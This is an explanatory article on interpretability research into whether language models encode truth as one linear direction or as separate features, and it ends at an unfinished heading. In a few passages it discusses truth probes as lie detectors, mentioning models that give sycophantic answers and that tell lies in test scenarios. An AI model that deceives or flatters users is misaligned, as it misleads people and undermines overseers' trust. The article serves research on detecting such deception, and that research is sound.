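# Do language models encode truth and falsehood as one axis or as separate features?

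## What one axis and separate features would each look like

When a large language model reads a factual statement, it computes long lists of numbers that an observer can often use to tell whether the statement is true. Researchers disagree about how these numbers encode that information. Truth and falsehood may be opposite ends of one line, like hot and cold on a thermometer. Or the model may represent the evidence for a claim separately from the evidence against it.

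A language model given the statement "The city of Paris is in France." splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, each layer adding its result to a running total called the residual stream. The value of that total at one token and one layer is an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, an activation has 4,096 numbers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave that model this sentence and about 1,600 others of the same form in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, and recorded the activation at the closing full stop. A token's vector can draw only on the tokens up to that point, so only the full stop's vector can draw on the whole sentence.

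An experiment also supports looking at activations from the end of a statement. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran a model on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and swapped in activations from a run on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. Swaps over the statement's last word and punctuation were among the few that moved the model's answer towards "TRUE".

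### Measuring and moving an activation

The tools are easiest to see with activations of two numbers instead of 4,096. Suppose four statements have these:

| Statement | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (4, 1) |
| Tokyo is in Japan | true | (2, 3) |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (1, 1) |
| Tokyo is in France | false | (−1, 3) |

The first number is higher when the statement is true, and the second depends only on the city. The true statements average (3, 2) and the false ones (0, 2). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives (3, 0), the difference-in-means direction, which Marks and Tegmark call the mass-mean direction. We score an activation along this direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products, which gives 12, 6, 3 and −3 for the four statements.

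A linear probe classifies an activation by projecting it onto one learned direction and comparing the score with a threshold. Here a threshold of 4.5 separates true from false. Many researchers instead find the direction by logistic regression, which adjusts it until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. The two methods can give different directions. If another property varies along a line that is not at right angles to truth, logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the interference. The tilted direction may classify well without being the line on which the model stores truth.

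AUROC measures how well a probe separates true statements from false ones without fixing a threshold. It is the share of true–false pairs in which the true statement scores higher. The toy probe ranks all four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1. Adding a true statement at (0, 2), which scores 0 and is therefore higher than only one of the two false statements, lowers the AUROC to 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order, which takes as much information as ranking every pair correctly.

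Cosine similarity compares two vectors by angle and ignores their lengths. The vector (3, 0) has a cosine of 1 with (1, 0), 0 with (0, 1) and −1 with (−2, 0). Much of the argument over how models encode truth and falsehood is about whether the directions found for them have a cosine near −1.

Steering changes the activation instead of reading it. Adding (3, 0) to the activation for the false statement "Paris is in Japan", at (1, 1), moves it to (4, 1), the same point as "Paris is in France". The remaining layers then process the altered activation, and the experimenter checks whether the model now treats the statement as true. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) writes this as changing the activation $x$ to $x + \alpha r$, where $r$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets how much of it is added. A related operation, ablation, removes the activation's component along the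 direction by changing $x$ to $x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. In the toy case, this sets the first number to zero, which makes the true and false statements about Paris identical.

### Why the test statements come in four kinds

A probe trained only on sentences like those above might have learned something simpler than truth. "Paris" and "France" often occur together in text, and a direction that tracked this association would classify all four statements correctly. Negating a statement reverses its truth value but leaves the same place names together, so experimenters use true and false statements of both polarities, affirmative and negated.

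| Statement | Polarity | Truth | Do city and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | affirmative | true | yes |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | affirmative | false | no |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | negated | true | no |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | negated | false | yes |

Truth and association agree in the affirmative rows and disagree in the negated ones, and so do truth and the probability a model assigns to the text. For LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of affirmative city sentences and their log probability. For negated sentences the correlation was −0.63, because the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in".

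### Four hypotheses

Under the single-axis hypothesis, one direction separates true statements from false ones, whether they are affirmative or negated. Falsehood is the opposite direction, so moving a statement's representation away from truth moves it equally towards falsehood. A probe that finds this axis from affirmative sentences should then work on negated ones.

Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposed a general truth direction and a second, polarity-dependent one. True statements score higher than false ones along the general direction, whether they are affirmative or negated. Along the polarity-dependent direction, true statements score higher if they are affirmative and lower if they are negated. With the general direction as the first coordinate, the four rows of the table above become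 (1, 1) for the true affirmative statement, (−1, −1) for the false affirmative, (1, −1) for the true negated and (−1, 1) for the false negated. A difference-in-means probe trained on the affirmative pair points along (2, 2). It scores both negated statements at 0, so it can't tell them apart. If the second component is twice as strong, the probe points along (2, 4) and scores the true negated statement at −6 and the false one at 6, so it gets both wrong. Poulis and colleagues observed this reversal in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where probes trained on affirmative city sentences had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones.

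How far this departs from a single axis depends on what the second direction represents. In the city sentences, it matches the last column of the table, which shows whether the city and country belong together. If the second direction only represents that association, then truth still has one axis and the probe has found a separate, related feature.

The separate-directions hypothesis departs further from the one-axis view. It holds that a model has one direction for "true" and another for "false", and that neither is the reverse of the other, so a statement can score high on both or low on both. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue for a version of this hypothesis. They define a statement as true for a model if the model's internal knowledge supports it enough to pass a threshold, false if that knowledge supports its negation enough,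 and neither if both fall short. Their examples of statements that are neither concern invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

A single direction can represent a "neither" category. Suppose the thresholds for true and false are both 0.8, and the model's support for a statement and its negation always sums to one. A statement at 0.5 then counts as neither, and one number is enough to determine that. Separate directions are needed only if the two kinds of support can vary independently, so that a claim about which the model has no information looks different from one with strong support on both sides. Logicians call the first case a gap and the second a glut, and have built systems of truth values called bilattices that distinguish them.

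The fourth hypothesis is that the direction separating true from false, or the end of it on which a given claim falls, changes with context or task. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a "factuality" direction in the model Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions on basic facts. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness. Answers to general science questions stayed in roughly the same place along this direction, while answers to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" swapped ends. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual sentences, their probes learned a direction almost at right angles to the one learned without the question.

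A probe should score "The children are wet" as more likely to be true if the text has just described children playing in water. Unrelated sentences placed before a statement should not change its score, but *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that they often did.

These hypotheses can be true together, or true at different depths of the same network. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements about cities separate in one direction, while the negations of those statements separate in the opposite direction. The two directions are at right angles somewhat later, and after that both sets separate along a shared direction. A result from one layer therefore doesn't settle the question for the whole network.

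### Two features on one line

A network can store two separate features on one line. A feature here is a property that the model itself represents and uses, and it doesn't need a line of its own. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to squeeze several features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually absent, the networks often stored two of them as an antipodal pair, pointing in opposite directions on the same line. Bal (2026) reproduced these pairs in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*.

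The trick relies on the ReLU, a non-linear function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A network can store features A and B as the single number $h = A - B$, then recover A as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and B as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only A is present, at 0.7, then $h$ is 0.7 and the network correctly recovers 0.7 for A and 0 for B. If only B is present, at 0.4, then $h$ is −0.4 and it correctly recovers 0 for A and 0.4 for B. But if A is 0.7 and B is 0.4 at the same time, $h$ is 0.3, and the network recovers 0.3 for A and 0 for B.

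Put "supported" for A and "contradicted" for B. A model could compute these two properties separately, in different parts of the network, and still store them where an outsider sees one clean truth axis with a cosine of −1 between its ends. They are natural candidates for sharing a line, because few claims have strong support on both sides, and Elhage and colleagues found that features which tend to exclude each other are the ones that end up opposed. The price is that a gap and an evenly balanced glut both land on zero. So a single line is compatible with two features, but it cannot carry everything that two independent scores could. (Sparse autoencoders, networks that try to recover such features from real models, run into the same ambiguity.)

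### What a probe finds and what a model uses

A high AUROC shows that a probe can read the property off the model's activations, but not that the model relies on the probe's direction when it produces an answer. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on sentences about cities and used their directions to steer LLaMA-2-13B on sentences about Spanish vocabulary. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, where the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The difference-in-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13, although the two kinds of probe classified the vocabulary sentences about equally well.

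*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for a direction shared across many kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics. The direction separated true from false well in all of them, but steering along it made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering along directions specific to one domain improved them. The paper also shows that a probe can fail to generalize even when a shared direction exists. Probes trained on ordinary facts scored only about 0.55 at spotting sycophantic lies, which are answers that a model changes to agree with the user, but a probe trained on all the domains together could spot these lies too.

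Successful steering is also limited evidence for a single truth axis. In Qwen2.5-7B, Yu and colleagues built sets of up to five directions at right angles to one another, and interventions along random mixtures of them flipped the model's yes-or-no answers about simple facts every time. An experimenter who tested only one direction might have mistaken it for the only truth axis.

The truth of a statement can also differ from the model's own assessment of it. Researchers label training sentences using maps and reference works. They would label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that Bissau may never have appeared in a given model's training data. A probe trained to classify that sentence as false then learns what the researchers know. Even when the model's assessment matches the label, simple uncontroversial sentences cannot distinguish "true" from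 "commonly believed", a limit that Marks and Tegmark acknowledge. Schouten and colleagues interpret their probe's output as the model's degree of belief, but grant that it might track what people generally believe.

### The unfamiliar claim

The difference matters in practice because much of this research is done in the hope of building a lie detector, a probe that flags when a model's output contradicts what the model internally represents as true. A one-axis detector with a single threshold would classify the sentence about Staakess and Marbate as either true or false, because every activation has some score on the axis.

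A single axis can include a band of doubt around the threshold, but this helps only if unfamiliar claims fall inside the band. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave three true-or-false probes a statistical rule that let them return "neither", and the probes still often classified claims about invented things as true or false with high confidence. An auditor who trusted such a reading could accuse a model of lying about a city it has no information on, or mistake a guess for knowledge. A detector with separate scores for "true" and "false" could report that both were low, provided that the model represents support for each separately and in a form that a probe can read.

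## The case for a single truth axis

On the single-axis view, the same direction should separate true statements from false ones on every topic, with the sign of a statement's score along it giving the truth value. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) states this as a rule in which a probe with direction $\theta$ classifies a statement with activation $h$ as correct if $\theta^{\top}h \geq 0$. The hyperplane is the flat boundary between truth and falsehood, where $\theta^{\top}h = 0$. It is universal if the same boundary works across tasks and topics.

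The axis can be found without labels. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, takes pairs of statements that differ only in truth value, subtracts one statement's activation from the other's, and looks for the direction that dominates the differences. This method identifies the axis but not which end of it is "true".

### Marks and Tegmark's datasets

The founding study is Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth*. Its 2023 version covers LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B, and the 2024 revision covers LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The statements they wrote themselves are simple, unambiguous and uncontroversial, so a probe's failure would be hard to blame on gaps in the model's knowledge.

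| Dataset | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. (true) | 1,496 |
| Spanish vocabulary | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". (false) | 354 |
| Larger than | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. (true) | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | Eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four. (false) | 1,980 |

They also negated every city and vocabulary statement, and joined city statements in pairs with "both … and" or "either … or". To guard against shortcuts, they matched the frequencies of the false countries to those of the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. For the same reason, they made each half of a "both" sentence true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, independently of the other half, so the whole sentence is true half the time.

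Three harder datasets from other researchers contain more varied, sometimes ambiguous claims. A control dataset contains no factual statements, only 10,000 passages that each end in either LLaMA-13B's most likely next word piece or its hundredth most likely. A probe trained on these passages learns to recognise likely text. Comparing it with the truth probes shows how much of their success could come from detecting likely text.

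### From plots to probes

Marks and Tegmark first plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds, without labels, the directions along which a set of points varies most. In LLaMA-13B, the true and false statements in the simple datasets formed visibly separate clusters along the top two directions. After they removed the top few directions, a new linear probe could barely distinguish true statements from false ones.

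The plots look this clean partly because the sentences differ in little else. Statements about companies, which follow several templates, cluster by template. The stronger test is whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another, because a direction that cleanly splits one dataset may not represent truth.

To test transfer to other datasets, Marks and Tegmark use the mass-mean direction $\theta$ as a probe, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}x)$, where $\sigma$ maps any score to between 0 and 1. For new statements from the training dataset, they use $\sigma(\theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x)$ instead. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary among statements with the same truth value, and multiplying by its inverse tilts the probe to cancel that variation. In the toy example with Paris and Tokyo, the tilt turns (3, 0) towards (1, 1), which scores both true statements at 5 and both false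 ones at 2. The tilted probe separates the training data better, but its direction depends on how those particular cities vary. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression also finds this tilted direction if the true and false activations have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread.

### How far the probes transfer

In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on the number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish vocabulary statements correctly, even though the two datasets share almost no words. This held for all three training methods Marks and Tegmark used. The probes could have detected likelihood instead of truth, since true vocabulary statements are also much more probable as text (the correlation is 0.95). But they are very unlikely to have learned likelihood from number comparisons, where it is almost unrelated to truth. For example, LLaMA-13B assigned a higher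 probability to the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four". Probes trained on the control passages did well on Spanish vocabulary but worse than chance on some datasets in which true statements are less probable than false ones.

The probes generalized better in the two larger models than in the 7-billion-parameter one. In a comment on the LessWrong post *How well do truth probes generalise*, Marks suggested that small models represent surface features of a text, which can separate true statements from false ones within one dataset but not across several. On this account, larger models also represent more abstract properties, potentially including truth.

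*How well do truth probes generalise* provides an independent test, using about 1,500 probes for Llama-2-13b-chat that cover eight training methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. It compares each probe's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets with that of the best probe for each dataset. Among probes from layer 13 onwards, 36% recovered more than 80% of that accuracy, and the top one, a difference-in-means probe, recovered 92.8%. This measure is generous, because guessing between two options already recovers at least half. The post offers two explanations for the shortfall: other features may interfere with a single notion of truth, or the model may have several highly correlated notions.

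The result is weaker on messier tasks. Liu and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and it scored 82% on that dataset but 54% on eight others. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70%, and an average of ten examples per dataset was enough. Variety helped more than volume, as one would expect if a shared direction exists but a probe trained on a narrow dataset misses it. However, their probe combines outputs from attention heads in several layers, so its boundary is not an axis at any one point in the network.

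The strongest recent evidence comes from a study of Llama-3.3-70B, in which Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four. They also trained a probe on all five kinds together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe, and repeated this. Each of the first five directions separated true from false well for every kind of truth.

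A model could have a single truth axis even if five directions each separate true statements from false ones. A logistic-regression probe is usually tilted away from the line between the true and false means, so removing its direction leaves part of the difference between them for the next probe to find. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that if removing one direction can erase all linear information about a two-way label, that direction must be the difference in means.

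### Negated statements

The most obvious challenge to a single axis comes from Marks and Tegmark's own data. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false city statements is roughly opposite to the direction for their negations at layer 6, at right angles to it at layer 11 and aligned with it at layer 15. In LLaMA-13B, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements are nearly opposite even at layer 13, the layer from which the researchers took activations.

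Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first represents something like "close association" between city and country, and that truth emerges as a separate feature in later layers. Suppose the two features lie at right angles, and that truth separates the statements by an amount $t$ and association by an amount $a$. True affirmative statements then differ from false ones by $(t, a)$, and true negated statements differ from false ones by $(t, -a)$. The cosine between these directions is

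$$\frac{t^{2} - a^{2}}{t^{2} + a^{2}}.$$

Before the truth feature appears, $t$ is 0 and the cosine is −1. The cosine reaches 0 when the two features are equally strong and approaches 1 as the truth feature becomes much stronger than the other. One truth axis and one feature that only correlates with truth can therefore produce all three stages.

One rival explanation is that the model has no truth feature, only a collection of features such as association and numerical size. Marks and Tegmark answer that one of these features would then have to track truth in every dataset and also influence the model's true-or-false answers. Another is that the model represents truth separately for each type of statement. Marks and Tegmark respond that probes generalize better when trained on statements together with their opposites, as expected if the opposites cancel a misleading feature. This evidence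 is weaker, because a probe trained on two types of statement could also combine two separate truth features. They acknowledge in the 2023 version that uncertainty remains.

If their explanation is right, the layer where the truth axis appears should depend on the kind of statement. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separate in later layers for compound sentences than for simple ones, and Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions emerge in later layers for reasoning tasks than for factual ones.

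### Why a truth axis might form

Training rewards a language model for predicting text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that separating true statements from false ones helps with prediction, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to call the Earth flat.

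Their evidence from real text is thin. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, about 2% of the events mentioned were labeled "certain-false", and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But this label marks events reported as not having happened, and an article can truthfully report several of those.

The main argument is a small model trained on artificial data. Each training example contains two facts, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British", where each subject has one correct attribute. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise the generator draws both at random. A model that can tell from the first fact which case it is in will predict the second attribute better. If there are many possible attributes, the average saving approaches

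$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho),$$

which is one bit when half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The simplest version has one layer, in which an attention head averages information from the words so far. Training gives each word a fixed contribution to that average. "France" adds a prediction of its stored attribute, "Paris", and subtracts a vector that stands for France. "Rome" adds the vector for the subject it belongs to, Italy, and subtracts a prediction of "Rome". After the false pair "France, Rome", the sum is

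$$-\alpha_1 e_{\text{France}} + \alpha_2 e_{\text{Italy}} + \beta_1 u_{\text{Paris}} - \beta_2 u_{\text{Rome}},$$

where $e$ marks the vector for a subject, $u$ marks a vector that makes a word more likely as output, and the coefficients are positive. After the true pair "France, Paris", the two subject terms both refer to France and the two output terms both refer to Paris. With equal coefficients, everything cancels. The model has compared the attribute it stored with the one it observed, and a mismatch leaves a residue.

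No linear probe can yet separate the true pairs from the false ones in these activations. The activations for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" have the same sum as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", because each word contributes the same vector whatever its partner. A linear score therefore has the same total over the true pairs as over the false ones, so it cannot rank both true pairs above both false ones.

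Layer normalization, which here divides an activation by its length, lets a linear probe separate true pairs from false ones. Suppose the current word and its position each contribute a component of size 1, and a false pair adds four leftover terms, also of size 1. The activation then has length $\sqrt{2}$ after a true pair and $\sqrt{6}$ after a false one. Dividing by these lengths shrinks the position component to 0.71 in the true case and 0.41 in the false one, and the probe can use this difference.

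The same division makes the model more confident after a true fact. When the model reaches "Churchill", it adds a prediction of "British". If the first fact was true, the activation is short, so the prediction stays relatively large after normalization and the model strongly favours "British". After "France, Rome", the activation is longer, so normalization weakens the prediction of "British", and the leftover prediction of "Paris" is equally strong.

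Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a fuller version, with 512 subjects and 99% true examples, and saw two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, the model memorized the facts and predicted the stored attribute with near certainty, even after a false first fact. After about 7,500 batches, a linear truth encoding appeared abruptly, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident in the stored attribute after a false first fact. A higher share of true examples delayed this second phase, which fits the smaller benefit of encoding truth when false examples are rarer.

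Larger models show parts of this pattern. In Llama-3-8B, the correct final word of a statement was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. During Pythia-6.9B's training, recall of facts rose early and a truth probe improved more slowly, with the two phases overlapping. But Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalization creates the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up over many layers. These results give some evidence that real models have an incentive to track truth, but the cancellation mechanism has only been shown to be possible.

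### Falsehood as a failed match

In the one-layer model, "false" has no pattern of its own, because the residues of false pairs have only their size in common. For example, the residue of "France, Rome" contains France, Italy, Paris and Rome, while the residue of "Japan, Oslo" contains none of these.

The model can learn this structure without false examples. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the simplest version separates true from false pairs even when trained only on true ones. When the model also learns where to direct its attention, training on true pairs alone no longer produces the encoding, because attention shifts away from the first fact. Training on false examples keeps the model using that fact, but it need not teach the model to recognize falsehood.

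With a threshold midway between 0.71 and 0.41, true pairs score about 0.15 above it and false pairs about 0.15 below. The two ends are therefore symmetric for a probe, but a high score represents a successful match and a low score represents only the absence of one. The output layer ignores the position component that this probe reads. The model's predictions change because normalization rescales everything else.

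### What a single axis predicts

If truth is a single axis, a statement and its negation should fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, at equal distances if distance represents confidence. Later studies found many probes that fail this test. Marks and Tegmark's explanation can account for failures in early layers, in small models and in probes trained only on affirmative statements, but not for a failure that persists when none of these conditions applies. The one-layer model provides no evidence about negation because it has no word for "not". It detects whether a subject and an attribute belong together. This is the association feature, whose relation to truth reverses under negation, so a real model would need a further step to derive truth from it.

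An unfamiliar statement should score near the midpoint if distance represents confidence. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test unfamiliar words, but the equations of their simplest model imply something else. A word absent from training contributes nothing to the comparison, so with the component sizes used above the scores are:

| Pair | Leftover terms | Score after normalization |
|---|---|---|
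| France, Paris | none | 0.71 |
| France, Rome | France, Italy, Paris, Rome | 0.41 |
| France, Marbate | France, Paris | 0.50 |
| Staakess, Marbate | none | 0.71 |

A claim about two invented places scores exactly as high as a known truth, because the model has nothing to compare and so detects no mismatch. Real models may well behave differently, but a truth axis alone does not guarantee that claims a model has no information about will score in the middle.

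The single-axis view treats two kinds of contradiction differently. A logical contradiction, such as "Paris is in France and Paris is not in France", is false, so it should score at the false end like any other false statement. A glut, a statement with strong evidence on both sides, should land near the midpoint with the gaps, which lack evidence either way. Both landed there when two features shared one line. The single-axis view therefore predicts that a model's truth representation cannot distinguish conflicting from missing evidence.

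## The case for a truth axis plus a negation axis

A probe that has found a model's truth axis should still work when "not" is added to the test statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this on Meta's LLaMA 30b in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that most of their probes did worse than chance.

Levinstein and Herrmann used a kind of probe introduced by Azaria and Mitchell, which is a small neural network instead of a single direction. It takes the activation at the last token before the full stop and returns a number from 0 to 1, meant to represent the model's degree of belief. The training data came from seven sets of labelled statements, nearly all affirmative, about animals, capitals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. To test a probe on scientific facts, they trained it on the other six sets. They then negated some of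 the facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested again. They did the same with companies.

In a second round, they trained new probes on all seven sets plus negated statements from the other topic. The training data for the probe tested on negated facts now included the affirmative version of every test statement, along with 550 negated statements about companies.

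| Test statements | Negated examples in training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | none added | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated facts | none added | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated facts | negated companies | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies | none added | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated companies | none added | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated companies | negated facts | 60% | 63% | 57% |

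About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score about 50%. At 37% accuracy, the probe still picks up something related to truth, because reversing all its verdicts would give 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature, which matches truth in affirmative sentences but not elsewhere. Their results leave open whether the model also has a representation of truth that applies to negated statements.

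### Two directions, four kinds of statement

Bürger and colleagues argue that it does, and that probes trained on affirmative statements miss it because a second direction gets in the way. They write the activation of a statement as

$$h = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is the general truth direction and $t_P$ is the polarity-dependent one. True and false statements therefore separate along $t_G + t_P$ when they are affirmative ($p = +1$) and along $t_G - t_P$ when they are negated ($p = -1$).

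Suppose $t_G$ is (1, 0), $t_P$ is (0, 2) and the topic average is (4, 3). A difference-in-means probe trained on the two affirmative statements below points along (5, 5) − (3, 1) = (2, 4).

| Statement | $\tau$ | $\tau p$ | Activation | Score along (2, 4) | Score along $t_G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 | (5, 5) | 30 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | −1 | (3, 1) | 10 | 3 |
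| Paris is not in Japan (true) | +1 | −1 | (5, 1) | 14 | 5 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +1 | (3, 5) | 26 | 3 |

With a threshold of 20, the probe gets both affirmative statements right and both negated ones wrong. The negated statements separate along (2, −4), and the cosine between the two directions is

$$\frac{2 \times 2 + 4 \times (-4)}{\sqrt{20}\,\sqrt{20}} = \frac{-12}{20} = -0.6.$$

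A score along $t_G$ classifies all four correctly with a threshold of 4. A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot find this direction, because $p$ never changes in its training data and $t_G$ and $t_P$ always vary together.

A few negated examples do not solve the problem. If a fraction $q$ of both the true and the false training statements are negated, the difference in means becomes $(2,\ 4(1-2q))$. In this example the probe ranks negated statements correctly only when $q$ exceeds 3/8, and it points exactly along $t_G$ when $q$ is 1/2. Levinstein and Herrmann's seven affirmative sets contain about 16,000 statements, so the 550 negated ones made up about 3% of the training data. Their network could have learned a separate rule for such a small group, but doing so would have reduced its training loss very little. The second round was therefore a weak test of whether LLaMA 30b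 has a general truth direction.

The second direction, $t_P$, records the product of truth and polarity, which is +1 for true affirmative and false negated statements. It is easy to confuse with polarity itself. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a plane spanned by a truth axis and a polarity axis, in which the four kinds of statement form a rectangle. The four activations in the table also form a rectangle, but the two affirmative ones sit at opposite corners. If the second axis only recorded whether a sentence contained "not", the affirmative statements would share one side and the negated ones the opposite side. Both pairs would then separate in the same direction, and no probe would invert.

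In the city sentences, that product matches the association between city and country, so the equation describes the same geometry as Marks and Tegmark's explanation of the negation results. Their two features also give a cosine of −0.6 when association is twice as strong as truth. The plane is therefore compatible with a single truth axis.

### Why two dimensions do not separate truth from falsehood

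Both direction terms in the equation contain $\tau$, so changing a statement from true to false while keeping its polarity reverses both terms. True and false statements then lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the topic average. The second dimension handles negation and does not let the model represent evidence for a claim independently of evidence against it. If the equation can represent a claim that is neither true nor false, it does so at $\tau = 0$, the midpoint where the single-axis view also puts it.

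This opposition is an assumption of the model, so fitting the model could not have revealed it. If a topic has equally many true and false statements, its average $\mu$ lies halfway between the mean of the true statements and the mean of the false ones. Measured from that point, the two means are exact opposites whatever the network represents, even if it has separate features for "true" and "false".

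### The classifier

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this model, called TTPD for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad restate its training step by step. It first subtracts the average activation from every training example to give a matrix $\bar{X}$, with one row per statement. Ordinary least squares then finds the truth direction from the labels $y$, which are +1 or −1:

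$$\theta_t = (\bar{X}^{\top}\bar{X})^{-1}\bar{X}^{\top}y.$$

Next, logistic regression finds a direction $\theta_p$ that separates affirmative from negated statements. Unlike $t_P$, $\theta_p$ represents polarity itself. The classifier projects each activation onto $\theta_t$ and $\theta_p$, sums the two scores using learned weights, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability.

The polarity score is useful because "not" can shift the truth scores of true and false statements alike. Suppose true and false affirmative statements score 1 and −1 for truth, while true and false negated ones score 3 and 1. No threshold works for all four, because a true affirmative statement and a false negated one both score 1. Subtracting 2 from the score of every negated statement fixes this, and the polarity score identifies those statements. Adding two weighted projections is the same as projecting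 once onto the weighted sum of the two directions, so the classifier is still a linear probe that scores every statement along one direction, from false to true.

In the final paper, Bürger and colleagues report 94% accuracy both on factual statements and on more complex lies. The lies come from 52 scenarios by Pacchiardi and colleagues, in which the model itself produces a lie after some context. The conference slides list accuracy on these lies as 93.8%, plus or minus 1.5 points. Earlier versions reported 82% in a conference abstract and 95% in a forum summary. The summary compared TTPD with logistic regression, at 79%, and with contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no truth labels, at 73%. With only 52 scenarios, a different result on one changes the accuracy by nearly two percentage points.

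The training set consisted of simple statements on a limited range of topics, so success on these scenarios is more impressive than success on new facts. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and two versions of LLaMA3-8B. "Universal" in the paper's title refers to this recurrence across models as well as to the range of statements.

### Is the general direction a feature or a mixture?

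A direction that works for both polarities could still be a blend of several features. On the AI Alignment Forum, a reader, Kretschmar, asked whether $t_G$ is an elementary feature that the model uses or a combination of others. One suggested component was "true or French, but not both". This feature matches truth in English text, so training a probe on English cannot separate the two, but it is the opposite of truth in French text. If the learned direction contains plain truth with strength $g$ and this other feature with strength $f$, then, as with negation, true and false French statements separate by $g - f$, and the probe inverts when $f$ is larger.

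Bürger replied that the experiments could not rule this out, since no one can test every possible change in the data. He pointed out, as evidence for an elementary feature, that $t_G$ generalized to new topics, new types of statement, the lie scenarios and statements ending in other tokens, such as an exclamation mark. A fragile mixture would probably have failed on the lies told in conversation, which differ from the training sentences in many ways at once. The exclamation mark is less informative, because it also ends a sentence and Kretschmar's other example was a feature for "true and at the end of a sentence".

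Later tests of linear probes found some of the failures that a mixture would produce. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie but poorly to longer ones. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, a report on a lie-detection contest, found that each of the five linear probes tested inverted on at least one dataset unlike its training data. Inversion is stronger evidence of a mixture than a loss of accuracy, because a direction containing only truth and irrelevant noise could fall towards chance on new data but would not be systematically wrong. However, these probes target deception and may not have found the same direction as $t_G$.

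### Does the second direction last?

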